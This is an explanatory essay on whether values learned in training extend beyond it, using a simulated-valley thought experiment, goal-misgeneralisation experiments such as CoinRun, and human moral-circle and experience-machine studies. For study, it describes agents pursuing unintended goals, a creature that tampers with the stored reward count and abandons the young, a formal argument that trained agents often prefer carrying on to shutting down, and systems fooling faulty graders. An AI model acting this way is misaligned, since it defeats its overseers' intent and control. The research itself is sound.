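# Whether values learned in one environment extend to things outside it

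## What does it mean for a value to extend beyond the place where it was learned?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some states of affairs and prevent others. Animals, people and some computer programs are agents. Natural selection shaped what animals want over many generations, in the habitats where their ancestors lived. Engineers shape artificial agents by training them, which means running them through many situations and adjusting them according to how well they do. Both processes take place in a limited set of situations, and the agent may later meet things that none of those situations contained. The question is whether it will care about those things.

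The hardest version of the question concerns simulation. Suppose creatures evolve inside a computer simulation of a landscape and come to care about things in that landscape. They have never seen any part of the world outside the computer. If they found out about that world, would anything in it matter to them? Philosophers ask this about whole simulated civilisations, but a much smaller case is enough to explain the concepts.

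### How selection and reward produce wants

Natural selection needs only inherited differences that affect reproduction. If animals with a slightly stronger taste for sugar leave more offspring, the taste spreads. The result is an animal that likes sugar, usually not one that wants descendants and has worked out that sugar helps it have them.

People often confuse these two. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, explain why. Biologists speak loosely of the "goal" of evolution, and some mechanisms in the mind really do pursue goals, so it is easy to conclude mistakenly that organisms strive to maximise their reproduction. On their account, selection built today's adaptations under past conditions, without foresight of present ones. When an animal's behaviour still serves its reproduction, that is because the present happens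 to resemble the past in the ways that matter to the adaptation. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* illustrates the point with ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have eaten, yet still tastes good to us. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses another common example, contraception, to show that pleasure, love and curiosity once went together with leaving more offspring but no longer do.

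Reinforcement learning is the training method that most resembles this. At each step, a program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. The learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that it more often takes actions that lead to a high total reward. Reinforcement learning changes a single agent as it acts, rather than a lineage over generations as evolution does. Both kinds of process shape an animal. Natural selection determines what it finds rewarding, and the animal learns during its life how to get it.

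Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized this two-level arrangement. They distinguish a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, from a reward function r, which drives its learning from moment to moment. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest expected value of F(h), where h is the history of an agent that learns with r in an environment drawn at random from some set. This definition allows the optimal r to differ from F, as it did in their experiments.

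One of those experiments took place on a grid of six squares by six, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, so it penalised thirst in its own right, even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best of those that ignored thirst also penalised it. If the penalty was too large, agents stayed well watered but ate too seldom.

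That experiment used an exhaustive search instead of evolution. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let the rewards evolve. Their simulated creatures inherit a reward function from a parent, with random mutations, and learn during life to collect that reward. Whether they breed or die depends on their age and energy. As one would expect, a positive reward for eating evolved. Some creatures also evolved to find movement slightly unpleasant, which saves energy, while others evolved to find it strongly rewarding, although this can make them overactive and poor at foraging.

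*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) describes a later simulation in which prey inherited a positive or negative reward for seeing a predator. In two of five runs of the default version, which differed only in their random seeds, most of the prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. Those two populations had also evolved a strong liking for each other's company, and the experimenters suggest that living in groups may have protected them as fear otherwise would. Five runs are few, and a sensor reading multiplied by a weight is far from an emotion, but the same survival rules led to different rewards in different runs.

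*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself pursues nothing. A plant mostly runs heuristics that selection has picked out. Humans do plan and pursue goals, but hardly anyone's goals include the frequency of their own genes in the population. The paper warns that its comparison between evolution and machine learning is an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. The comparison does show that a system's goals can differ from what it was optimised to do, but not how often this happens in trained machines or in which direction.

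### A valley in a computer

In one thought experiment, a computer simulates a valley with grass, winters and predators, where creatures live in small bands. At the end of each season, the program counts how many of the young around each adult are well fed, stores the count, and gives the most offspring to the adults with the highest counts. Offspring inherit their parents' dispositions with small random changes. After thousands of generations, the adults go hungry so that the young can eat, and they search for strays in the snow. It seems fair to say they value well-fed young.

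The *training environment* is the set of situations in which selection, reward or correction acts on an agent's behaviour. For these creatures, it is life in the valley as it has been so far. It doesn't include a flood that has never happened or a second valley beyond the hills. The *host world* is the world that contains the computer running a simulated environment, including the room the computer is in, its electricity supply, and the people who wrote the program.

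The *object* of a value is the thing or kind of thing whose condition the agent cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire identifies a desire with a disposition to act. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some. But if she has gone to the kitchen every afternoon and come back with tea, she may have wanted tea, any hot drink, or ten minutes away from her desk. We can learn something about which she wanted by seeing what she does when the tea runs out.

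The *scope* of a value is how far its objects extend in space, time and kind. A creature's concern might stop at the hills or extend beyond them. It might include young who will be born in a thousand years, or the young of another species. The host world is remote in all three ways, because creatures in the valley can't walk there, time there may pass at a different rate, and its inhabitants have a very different kind of body.

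A value extends to the host world, then, if some of the value's objects are there. This is different from saying that the agent would pick up a new value if it went. A dry sponge would soak up water it has never touched, and a creature may likewise already have a disposition that no event in the valley has triggered. It may instead have no settled disposition about things so unlike anything it knows, in which case there is no answer yet to whether the value extends to them.

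### Wanting the computer to keep running

Caring about the host world can mean two things, and most of the confusion comes from mixing them up. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define terminal goals as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end. Similarly, *terminal concern* for a thing is caring about it for its own sake, and *instrumental concern* is caring about it for what it brings. Whether a concern is terminal or instrumental depends on whose ends are in question. In the grid experiment, for example, drinking was only a means to fitness, but the best reward function penalised thirst directly, much as it rewarded food.

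Instrumental concern for the host world comes cheap. If the computer stops, the valley stops, and the young stop with it. A creature that understood this would want the electricity to stay on, and it would want the same if it cared about grass, or about its own comfort. Almost any goal that concerns the valley will do. (A creature that wanted the valley to end would be an exception.)

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) works out how such reasoning might go for people. He imagines a program that simulates a party to amuse one real visitor. If the visitor leaves the building, the program may erase the guests and generate a street instead. Simulated guests who want to live as long as possible should therefore discourage anyone from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. More generally, Hanson advises people who might be living in a simulation to be entertaining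 and to keep the famous people around them happy, since a visitor is most likely to be playing someone famous. People could follow this advice to please beings in the host world without feeling any affection for them. Hanson also thinks the possibility of simulation gives people reason to live more for today and to care less about others in their own world, some of whom may be crude stand-ins.

He also describes a case in which these motives no longer apply. If every simulation were an exact and complete copy of human history, including the indefinite future, nobody could prolong their world by pleasing its audience. Being simulated would then make a practical difference only to people who care about influencing "real" history or about what "real" people think of them.

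The valley allows a similar test. Suppose the operators seal the machine, give it a power supply that will never fail, and make it impossible for anyone to add to the valley or take away from it. Suppose also that the creatures know this. They then have nothing to gain or fear from the host world. If they would still give something up to change how things go there, they care about it for its own sake. The dispute is about this terminal concern, because instrumental concern follows from nearly any goal, so we learn very little about a creature from the fact that it has it.

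### Four readings of one value

What do the creatures value, then, when they value well-fed young? At least four answers fit everything they have done:

- (a) the young of this valley;
- (b) any young, anywhere;
- (c) the experience of seeing fed young;
- (d) the number that the program stores to decide who reproduces.

In the valley these go together. When a creature feeds a hungry youngster, it helps one of the valley's young, and so one of the world's young. It also produces the sight of a fed youngster and raises the stored count. The count differs from the others because it is stored in a memory chip in the host world. The creatures would have been changing an object in that world every time they shared a meal, though they had never heard of computers.

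The readings have different implications in situations that never arose in the valley. In the table, the machine is sealed as just described, except for the one opening each case needs, and the creature understands its situation.

| What the creature values | Hungry young in the host world | A device that fakes the sight of fed young | Access to the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The young of this valley | Has no reason to help | Refuses it, since the young would still be hungry | Leaves the number alone |
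| (b) Any young, anywhere | Wants them fed, and will give something up for it | Refuses it, for the same reason | Leaves the number alone |
| (c) The experience of seeing fed young | Helps only if it gets to watch, and a good picture would do as well | Accepts it | Leaves the number alone, unless a change brings the sight |
| (d) The stored number | Has no reason to help | Has no use for it, since the count stays where it was | Raises the number directly and stops feeding the young |

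Each case identifies one kind of creature. The creature that cares only about the young of its own valley is the only one that passes up all three offers.

Two of the four values concern things in the host world, but they would lead to very different conduct. A creature that cares about any young anywhere would want to feed the host world's children. A creature that cares about the stored number would let those children starve, along with its own valley's young, once it could write to the chip. So it matters what in the host world a creature cares about, not only whether it cares about anything there.

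This list of readings is incomplete, and real motives are probably mixed. A creature might care a lot about the young in its valley, care a little about young elsewhere, and also enjoy seeing them. Some readings also require more sophisticated concepts than others. A creature needs only to recognise young and hunger to care about hungry young, but to care about the stored number it needs some concept of that number, even if only as "whatever decides who breeds", and nothing in valley life obviously provides one. Someone who holds the action-based theory of desire could reply that the creature might already have the disposition, which would show once it learned that the number exists.

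AI developers are in the same position as the valley's operators. They train a system on exercises, simulations and graded conversations, then deploy it among things that were not in its training. If several different sets of values could explain the system's good behaviour in training, developers cannot tell from that behaviour alone which set it has.

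## Does training settle which things a value covers?

If two values lead to the same conduct throughout training, no reward or correction can favour one over the other, however long training lasts. Researchers have formalised this point in two ways, which show how much depends on one assumption.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, treat a goal as a list of rewards, one number for each state the world could be in. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every list of rewards under which the trained agent's action in each visited state has the highest expected reward.

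For a creature in the simulated valley, this set of goals is huge. One goal assigns a high number to states in which the host world's children are well fed, another assigns those states zero, and another assigns them a negative number. Under all of these goals, the creature should share food with the valley's young.

Krakovna and Kramar build their main result on this freedom. If we take a goal in the set and shuffle the rewards of the unvisited states among themselves, the new goal is also in the set, since the rewards the agent received in training stay the same. (Strictly, this requires that no action the agent passed up in training would have led to one of those states. A sealed valley meets the condition, because no creature in it ever had the chance to walk out.)

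They then imagine that the trained agent arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly by returning to them. If shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of these other states produces a new goal that fits the training just as well. Carrying on is best under the new goal if the agent gives enough weight to the future. With n such states, there are at least n goals under which carrying on is best for each goal under which shutting down is best. If n is nine, carrying on is best under at least 90% of the goals.

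To make a prediction from this, Krakovna and Kramar make the strong assumption that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. A creature that had spent its life feeding the young would then be as likely to prefer the host world's children hungry as fed, because swapping those two rewards changes nothing in the valley. Its attitude to new things would be unrelated to anything it had learned. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications they would like later work to relax.

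The more recent version, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), avoids it but reaches a weaker conclusion. The paper considers a training environment under a range of conditions, such as mild and hard winters. The environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals if, under every condition in training, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both. This is stricter than requiring both goals to be in the training-compatible set, because the agent's actions can suit two goals in that set even when an alternative it never tried would suit only one of them.

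Their Lemma 1 concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend, even though their feedback was correct. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival, and that under some condition outside training, everything that is best for the rival is very bad for the intended goal. Then if a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it could produce one that misgeneralises. To prove this, they consider an agent that does what is best for the rival goal under all conditions. The method could have produced this agent because its behaviour in training is also best for the intended goal, but under the condition outside training, its behaviour is very bad for that goal.

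The lemma assumes the agent is perfectly competent, both in training and under the new conditions. It also assumes the training method has no tendency to produce one perfect performer rather than another, or at least none that the developers know of. Real training methods do have such tendencies, so the lemma shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is.

Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether training can make an AI system honest. In one of their examples, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the labels are always right in training, a system that predicts correctness does exactly as well as one that predicts what the engineer would think. Their predictions differ only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

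They also prove that when engineers make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally gives the engineer's answer, even when the system has better information. Training then settles the conduct, but against the designers' wishes. The valley's program could have the same defect. If it always failed to count young who sheltered in caves, adults who fed those young would gain nothing, and over the generations such adults would die out. The survivors might care about the stored count, or they might just as well care about young in the open air. Either value would produce conduct that fits the faulty count perfectly, so their conduct wouldn't show which one they held.

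### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experimental example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a small network in an arcade game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. In the basic version, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

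Then the experimenters moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a rerun in which a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have attracted it to some extent.

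They next trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed at random. Doing this in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports a gentler variation in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. This limited range was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere in the level, including positions where they never appeared in training.

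A small share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a rival goal is not always enough to prevent misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three games in which a mouse moves through a maze, and varied the share of training levels where the two goals called for different behaviour. In two of the games, ordinary training produced misgeneralisation until about 10% of levels were of this kind. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it.

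They also show why a few levels that reveal a wrong goal may not be enough to correct it. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1, and an agent pursues the wrong goal everywhere. If only 1% of levels reveal the difference, its average score falls short of the best by at most 0.01. Any training method that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Their remedy is a second program that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short and trains it on more of them. This worked in many cases where ordinary training failed. If none of the original levels revealed the difference, it could work only if the program could create levels that did.

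No situation inside a sealed valley reveals whether a value covers the host world. More generations or a larger population won't change that.

### What breaks the tie

In Langosco and colleagues' games, agents trained with different random seeds learned the same wrong behaviour, so something other than chance or the reward must have favoured it. *Inductive bias* is the general name for whatever makes a learning process prefer one of several solutions that fit its data equally well.

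One of Langosco and colleagues' mazes shows an inductive bias. An agent learned to go to a yellow line, and the experimenters then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. They suggest that learners favour goals that use simpler features or that they can achieve more often. Keys fit the second description, because the agent picks up a key before it can open a chest.

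Another CoinRun test, in which the experimenters made the wall at the end of the level passable, provides stronger evidence. The agent's network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been during training. The actor reached the wall in 114 trials and went through it every time. Both parts had learned from the same levels and shared much of the same network, yet they generalised differently, so the levels alone cannot explain what either of them learned.

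The order in which an agent learns things can also affect what its values cover. An agent that first learns to run right will collect nearly every coin in training, so it will make few mistakes from which it could learn to care about coins. An agent that could already recognise coins when its training began might have learned to pursue them instead. Similarly, a valley creature could come to care about whatever it can recognise when caring first becomes useful. If it can tell its own band by smell before it can tell young animals from old ones, it may end up caring about the smell.

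The concepts a model has before it is trained with rewards are therefore important. The CoinRun agent learned to see and to play at the same time. A modern language model, by contrast, has read about children in thousands of settings, real and imaginary, before anyone rewards it for being kind to them, so it already has a broad concept of a child. That makes it easier for a broad value to form, but the model also has many narrow concepts, and only experiments on such models can show which concepts its values attach to.

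### A calculation, and how to reverse it

Researchers often describe inductive bias as a preference for simplicity. One way to make this precise is to write each candidate value in a code and count its length, L, in bits. A *length-weighted prior* gives each value an initial probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the probability.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that "young should be well fed" takes 20 bits and the clause "only in this valley" adds 10. The unrestricted value is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the restricted one. Evidence changes these odds only to the extent that one value predicts it better than the other. The two values predict exactly the same behaviour throughout valley life, so after a thousand generations the odds are still 1,024 to 1. If there were no other candidates, the probability of the unrestricted value would be 1,024/1,025,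 or about 99.9%.

This looks like a good argument that values extend everywhere by default. Restricting a value to the training environment takes extra bits to specify and never improves the fit to the training data. It also requires the creature to have some idea of a boundary, which it may well lack if it has never heard of anywhere else.

But the lengths depend on the code. The calculation used a code with a short word for young animals in general. Suppose the creatures instead recognise young by a scent that comes from the valley's grass and a call that only the valley's bands teach. Their short word then means something like "small one that smells and calls like ours". To describe young animals in general, they would have to drop the scent and the call and spell out what is left, perhaps in terms of growth and dependence on adults. Suppose this longer description takes the extra 10 bits.

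| | Basic concept: any young animal | Basic concept: young with the valley's scent and call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "feed any young, anywhere" | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Length of "feed the valley's young" | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| Odds that the value extends beyond the valley | 1,024 to 1 in favour | 1,024 to 1 against |

In the right-hand column, the creature values helping the young, with no condition about whether they live in the valley. But it doesn't recognize a child in the host world as young.

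Switching between two general-purpose codes provably changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. This fixed amount stops mattering once enough evidence favours one candidate over the other. In the valley there is no such evidence, and a change of 10 bits in each description was enough to reverse the result. We therefore can't use the calculation to determine whether the creatures' concern extends to the host world unless we first know what concepts they have.

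CoinRun supports both halves of this. The agent's apparent goal, moving right, was simpler than going for the coin, and it was the wrong one. On the other hand, the agent did not stop at the wall, even though no training level had continued past it. It had learned the wrong object, but it hadn't learned a limit. (That is one network in one game, and a habit of moving right is a long way from caring about anything.)

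### Do values generalise worse than skills?

Suppose a creature from the valley does get out. It believes that ice always bears an adult's weight, which was true in the valley's hard winters. It cares about young with grey coats, because all the valley's young were grey. In the new place, the winters are mild and the young are brown. Before long, the creature falls through the ice and gives up that belief. It also walks past a hungry brown youngster, but nothing has gone wrong by its own standards, so it has no reason to change what it cares about.

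Some AI safety researchers expect values to generalise worse than skills. They argue that false beliefs get in the way of almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to correct them, but it has a reason to correct its values only if it already wants them to be different. In new surroundings, a capable system will therefore tend to correct its factual errors but keep any values its trainers would consider mistaken.

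They add that training shapes values less precisely than it shapes skills. Practice at one hard problem tends to help with others, even if the trainers set the problem up badly. A system that learns to fool a faulty grader still learns something useful about solving problems, but being rewarded for fooling people damages its values. Practice at mathematics also won't make a system care about hungry children.

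Critics reply that neural networks usually generalise well, and that pessimists underestimate how far this extends. One pessimistic argument is that, of the enormous number of goals a system could have, very few are good for us. But only a tiny fraction of a network's possible settings produce grammatical sentences, and training finds those settings anyway. If the number of possibilities were decisive, a language model would produce nonsense whenever it was given a sentence that wasn't in its training data. Because the same reasoning would wrongly rule out skills that do generalise, critics conclude that it fails for values too.

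The critics also argue that values do get corrected during training, by the reward. If half of a system's exercises concern good conduct, bad conduct lowers its reward as much as bad arithmetic does. As its conduct improves, the remaining mistakes become subtler and the feedback becomes more detailed. A system that has learned not to lie, for example, can go on to learn when a lie would be excusable. Language models also learn mostly from human writing, which is full of human values.

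The argument about numbers fails because learners strongly prefer some of the solutions that fit over others, which also makes Krakovna and Kramar's even draw implausible. The argument about ice still holds, because it concerns what happens after a system enters a new situation, when the trainers are no longer giving feedback. Good generalisation in networks bears on the values the system has when it first enters. A network could start there with sensible values and still have nothing to correct the small errors in them. How serious that is depends on how large the errors were at the start, and the two sides mostly disagree about that.

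The critics further reply that other agents correct values too. A creature whose values upset its neighbours may end up in a fight. That gives it a reason to change its behaviour, but no obvious reason to change what it cares about. It could feed the brown youngster purely to keep the peace, and its concern would then be instrumental.

Even if the pessimists are right, values may still extend beyond the environment where the agent learned them. The pessimists say that values generalise badly, meaning that they end up far from what the trainers intended. This can happen when a value spreads too widely as well as when it stops short. Without correction, broad values can persist as easily as narrow ones. For example, a creature that left the valley already caring about young of every colour would be under no pressure to stop.

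## Do humans care about things their ancestors never met?

Humans are the best-studied case of what happens to values when those who hold them meet something new. Natural selection shaped most human wants while people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers, but people now live among photographs, robots and news from other continents. Unlike the agents in CoinRun, humans can also tell us what they care about.

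### Triggers and objects

Many psychologists think the mind contains specialised mechanisms, or modules, that each handle one kind of input, such as faces or snakes. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes a module's *proper domain*, the category of things it evolved to pick out, from its *actual domain*, which is everything with the cues that switch it on. These cues are usually an imperfect but effective guide to the category. A snake detector that reacts to long, thin, winding shapes will catch most snakes, and also some garden hoses.

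Sperber's definitions concern mechanisms that inform an organism, but we can also apply them to a mechanism that makes it care. Adults tend to find big eyes, round cheeks and a large head endearing. These cues identified human infants well enough when little else had them. Puppies have them too, and some toy makers and robot designers now copy them. Pets and robots therefore fall in the actual domain of parental care but outside its proper domain, and the mechanism did not have to change for this to happen.

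Something can trigger a person's concern without being what the person cares about. Suppose a man hears crying from a pram, hurries over and finds a doll. He loses interest at once, because he wanted a baby to be all right and there is no baby. His neighbour, by contrast, cares about her dog itself. She knows it is not a child, but she pays for its operation and would do so even if she were never going to see it again. A robot with big eyes could be a mere trigger, like the doll, or something its owner cares about, like the dog. To tell which, we'd have to see what its owner would do for it after learning exactly what was inside.

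Resemblance is thus one way concern can extend to new things, including parts of the host world. A creature from the valley might well want to feed a hungry child it saw in the host world if the child looked enough like the valley's young. But the creature would know most of the host world only through descriptions, with no face to see or cry to hear. People sometimes send money after reading about a famine, so a description can be enough for them, but we still need to know how often it is and how much they will give up.

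### Who is inside the circle

Much of the psychological research starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's metaphor of an expanding *moral circle*, a boundary between the things whose welfare counts and everything else. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale for measuring the size of a person's circle. People place humans, animals, plants and other entities in an inner circle, in an outer circle, at the fringes, or outside the moral boundary. Earlier studies had offered only a choice between in and out. *Moral expansiveness short form*, which presents a briefer version of the scale, explains that this was too crude because someone may grant a thing a few basic rights without accepting any deep personal obligation towards it.

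Adults extend moral concern to others in a fairly stable order. According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, they care most about family, friends and members of their own group, less about outsiders, and still less about animals and the environment, and they exclude villains altogether. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports much the same order among Chinese participants in four studies. Family and close friends came first, followed by fellow citizens and respected figures such as superiors, then foreigners and stigmatised groups, while murderers came last and fell outside the boundary of moral concern.

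This order seems to depend more on relationship and conduct than on whether a thing was around when humans evolved. Our ancestors lived among animals and plants and must have known killers, yet people today give a murderer less concern than a foreigner from a continent their ancestors never saw. By that standard, people in the host world would rank low for being strangers rather than merely for being new, and perhaps lower still for having built a valley with predators in it.

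*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) uses one scale that extends past humans and animals to life elsewhere in the universe, then to plants and rocks, and finally to everything that exists. Across its seven studies, liberals' compassion leaned towards wide, loosely defined groups, and conservatives' towards smaller, better-defined ones. For example, liberals expressed more concern for friends relative to family than conservatives did. People who express concern for life on other planets are extending it to something no human has met and that may not exist. This is the closest these scales come to measuring concern for a host world. But people give up nothing by marking a questionnaire, and it's hard to know what they have in mind when they extend concern to all things in existence.

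There is some evidence that the answers mean more than that. In the six studies of *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston and colleagues linked scores to volunteering and to willingness to die to save others, including members of other human groups, animals and plants. The link to volunteering is more informative, because almost nobody ever has to act on a stated willingness to die for a plant. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* studied people known for unusual altruism and found that they gave moral weight to a wider range of beings than a comparison group did. People in the study with wider moral circles were also more likely to endorse helping others regardless of closeness or familiarity and, in some cases, to act on that view.

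Moral circles also differ in size between societies. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covers 36 countries, found smaller circles where people trusted others less, saw more economic inequality, or thought the social fabric was breaking down. These are correlations, so they can't show that distrust shrinks anyone's concern. Still, people in all 36 countries share nearly all of their evolutionary history. If that history had fixed the scope of human concern, we would expect it to vary much less between countries.

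### Two hundred thousand birds

Economists use a more demanding question, in which they describe a public good, such as clean lakes, and ask people how much they'd pay for it. One of these surveys has become a standard example of how little the numbers in a question can affect people's answers.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, recruited 1,205 people in two shopping malls in Georgia. Their questionnaire was about putting wire-net covers over open oil ponds to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in them. Households would pay for the covers through higher prices. About a third of the respondents read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another third read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. Schkade and Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Carson (1997) reports both sets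 of results in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*.

| Birds saved | Mall survey, mean offer | Mall survey, median offer | Think-aloud study, mean offer | Think-aloud study, median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $84 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $62 | $30 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $122 | $50 |

In the mall, people offered about four cents for each bird when there were 2,000 of them, and less than a twentieth of a cent when there were 200,000. Some decline is reasonable, because at four cents a bird the largest group would cost a household $8,000, which few respondents could promise. But limited income doesn't explain why the median stayed at $25, since most respondents could have offered a little more.

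Exxon paid for the mall survey. Its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. The company expected a damage claim based on surveys of this kind, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The researchers say that Exxon had no influence on their choice of questions.

Carson, who runs such surveys himself, thinks the evidence for insensitivity is weaker than people suppose. The questionnaire also described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a respondent who paid attention to those words would have seen little difference. A few huge offers also distort the means. When Carson analysed the mall data without the highest and lowest tenths of the offers, he found a statistically significant rise. He estimates that saving 2% of the birds instead of almost none raises the average offer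 from about $47 to about $64. Dropping the two largest offers from the think-aloud study gives means of $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise in the right order. He still concedes that the mall survey, if it can be trusted at all, is evidence of insensitivity.

Another of the studies he reanalysed asked about wilderness. People offered an average of $29 to protect one large area and $79 to protect all 57 areas, which together had about ten times as much land. People in these studies did offer more to protect more, but less than three times as much for ten times the land, and less than twice as much for a hundred times the birds. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only that people will pay more, not how much more. That is a fair defence of the survey method, but it doesn't show that human concern for distant creatures grows in proportion to their number.

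The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that the offers are so flat because people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, and one good cause gives about as much of it as another. If so, they resemble the valley creature that cares about the sight of fed young, because they are paying for a state of their own minds. Carson replies that an economist needn't care about the motive as long as people really would pay, but we need to know the motive to find out what a value is about.

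A detail of the mall survey counts against the idea that respondents wanted only a good feeling. People who offered no money could choose a reason from a list, which the researchers had compiled from remarks in trial runs, and one of the reasons was that the covers wouldn't work. Someone who makes that objection presumably wants birds to survive. People can care whether birds live without a clear sense of the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 of them. This reading seems to me less cynical than Kahneman and Knetsch's, and it fits the figures equally well.

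The survey tested how numbers affect people's concern, not how novelty does, since our ancestors knew birds well. It suggests that people who cared about a population in the host world might care little more about a large one than a small one.

### Would you leave the machine?

Participants in these studies weren't asked to imagine that they live in a simulation, so the nearest evidence comes from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974 and revised in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the later version. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember entering. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Would you plug in for the rest of your life?

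Nozick used the experience machine to challenge the view that only how life feels from the inside can make it go well or badly for the person living it. If people refuse the machine, they apparently want something besides experience. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original question to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality.

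But those students believed they were already living in reality, so refusing also let them keep the life they had. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question to separate the desire for reality from the desire to keep one's current life. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake. Your brain has been in an experience machine, and your whole life so far has been a computer program. You are then asked whether you want to unplug.

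When De Brigard gave no details of the life outside, 54% chose to leave. When he said that the person was really an inmate of a maximum-security prison, 13% chose to leave, and when he said that the person was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. Weijers reports that 59% preferred to stay in a further version, which added that life outside was nothing like the life the person knew.

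The 13% who chose reality are often cited alone, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes people sound almost indifferent to reality. But the other 87% were refusing to go to prison. Each group also had only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student.

De Brigard concludes that people value the life they are used to, virtual or not. In his view, most people who refuse Nozick's experience machine show *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that risk aversion may also influence them, and cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

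His reversal is also biased, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by describing a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and now had to choose one for good. About 55% of students thought Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16% who had chosen Nozick's machine for themselves. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 percentage points of the difference to removing distracting details from the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly.

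Boris had enjoyed himself far more in the machine, though, so his case doesn't show that people place no value on reality. They might value both reality and pleasure and think that enough pleasure makes up for losing touch with reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by making the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said that Boris should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

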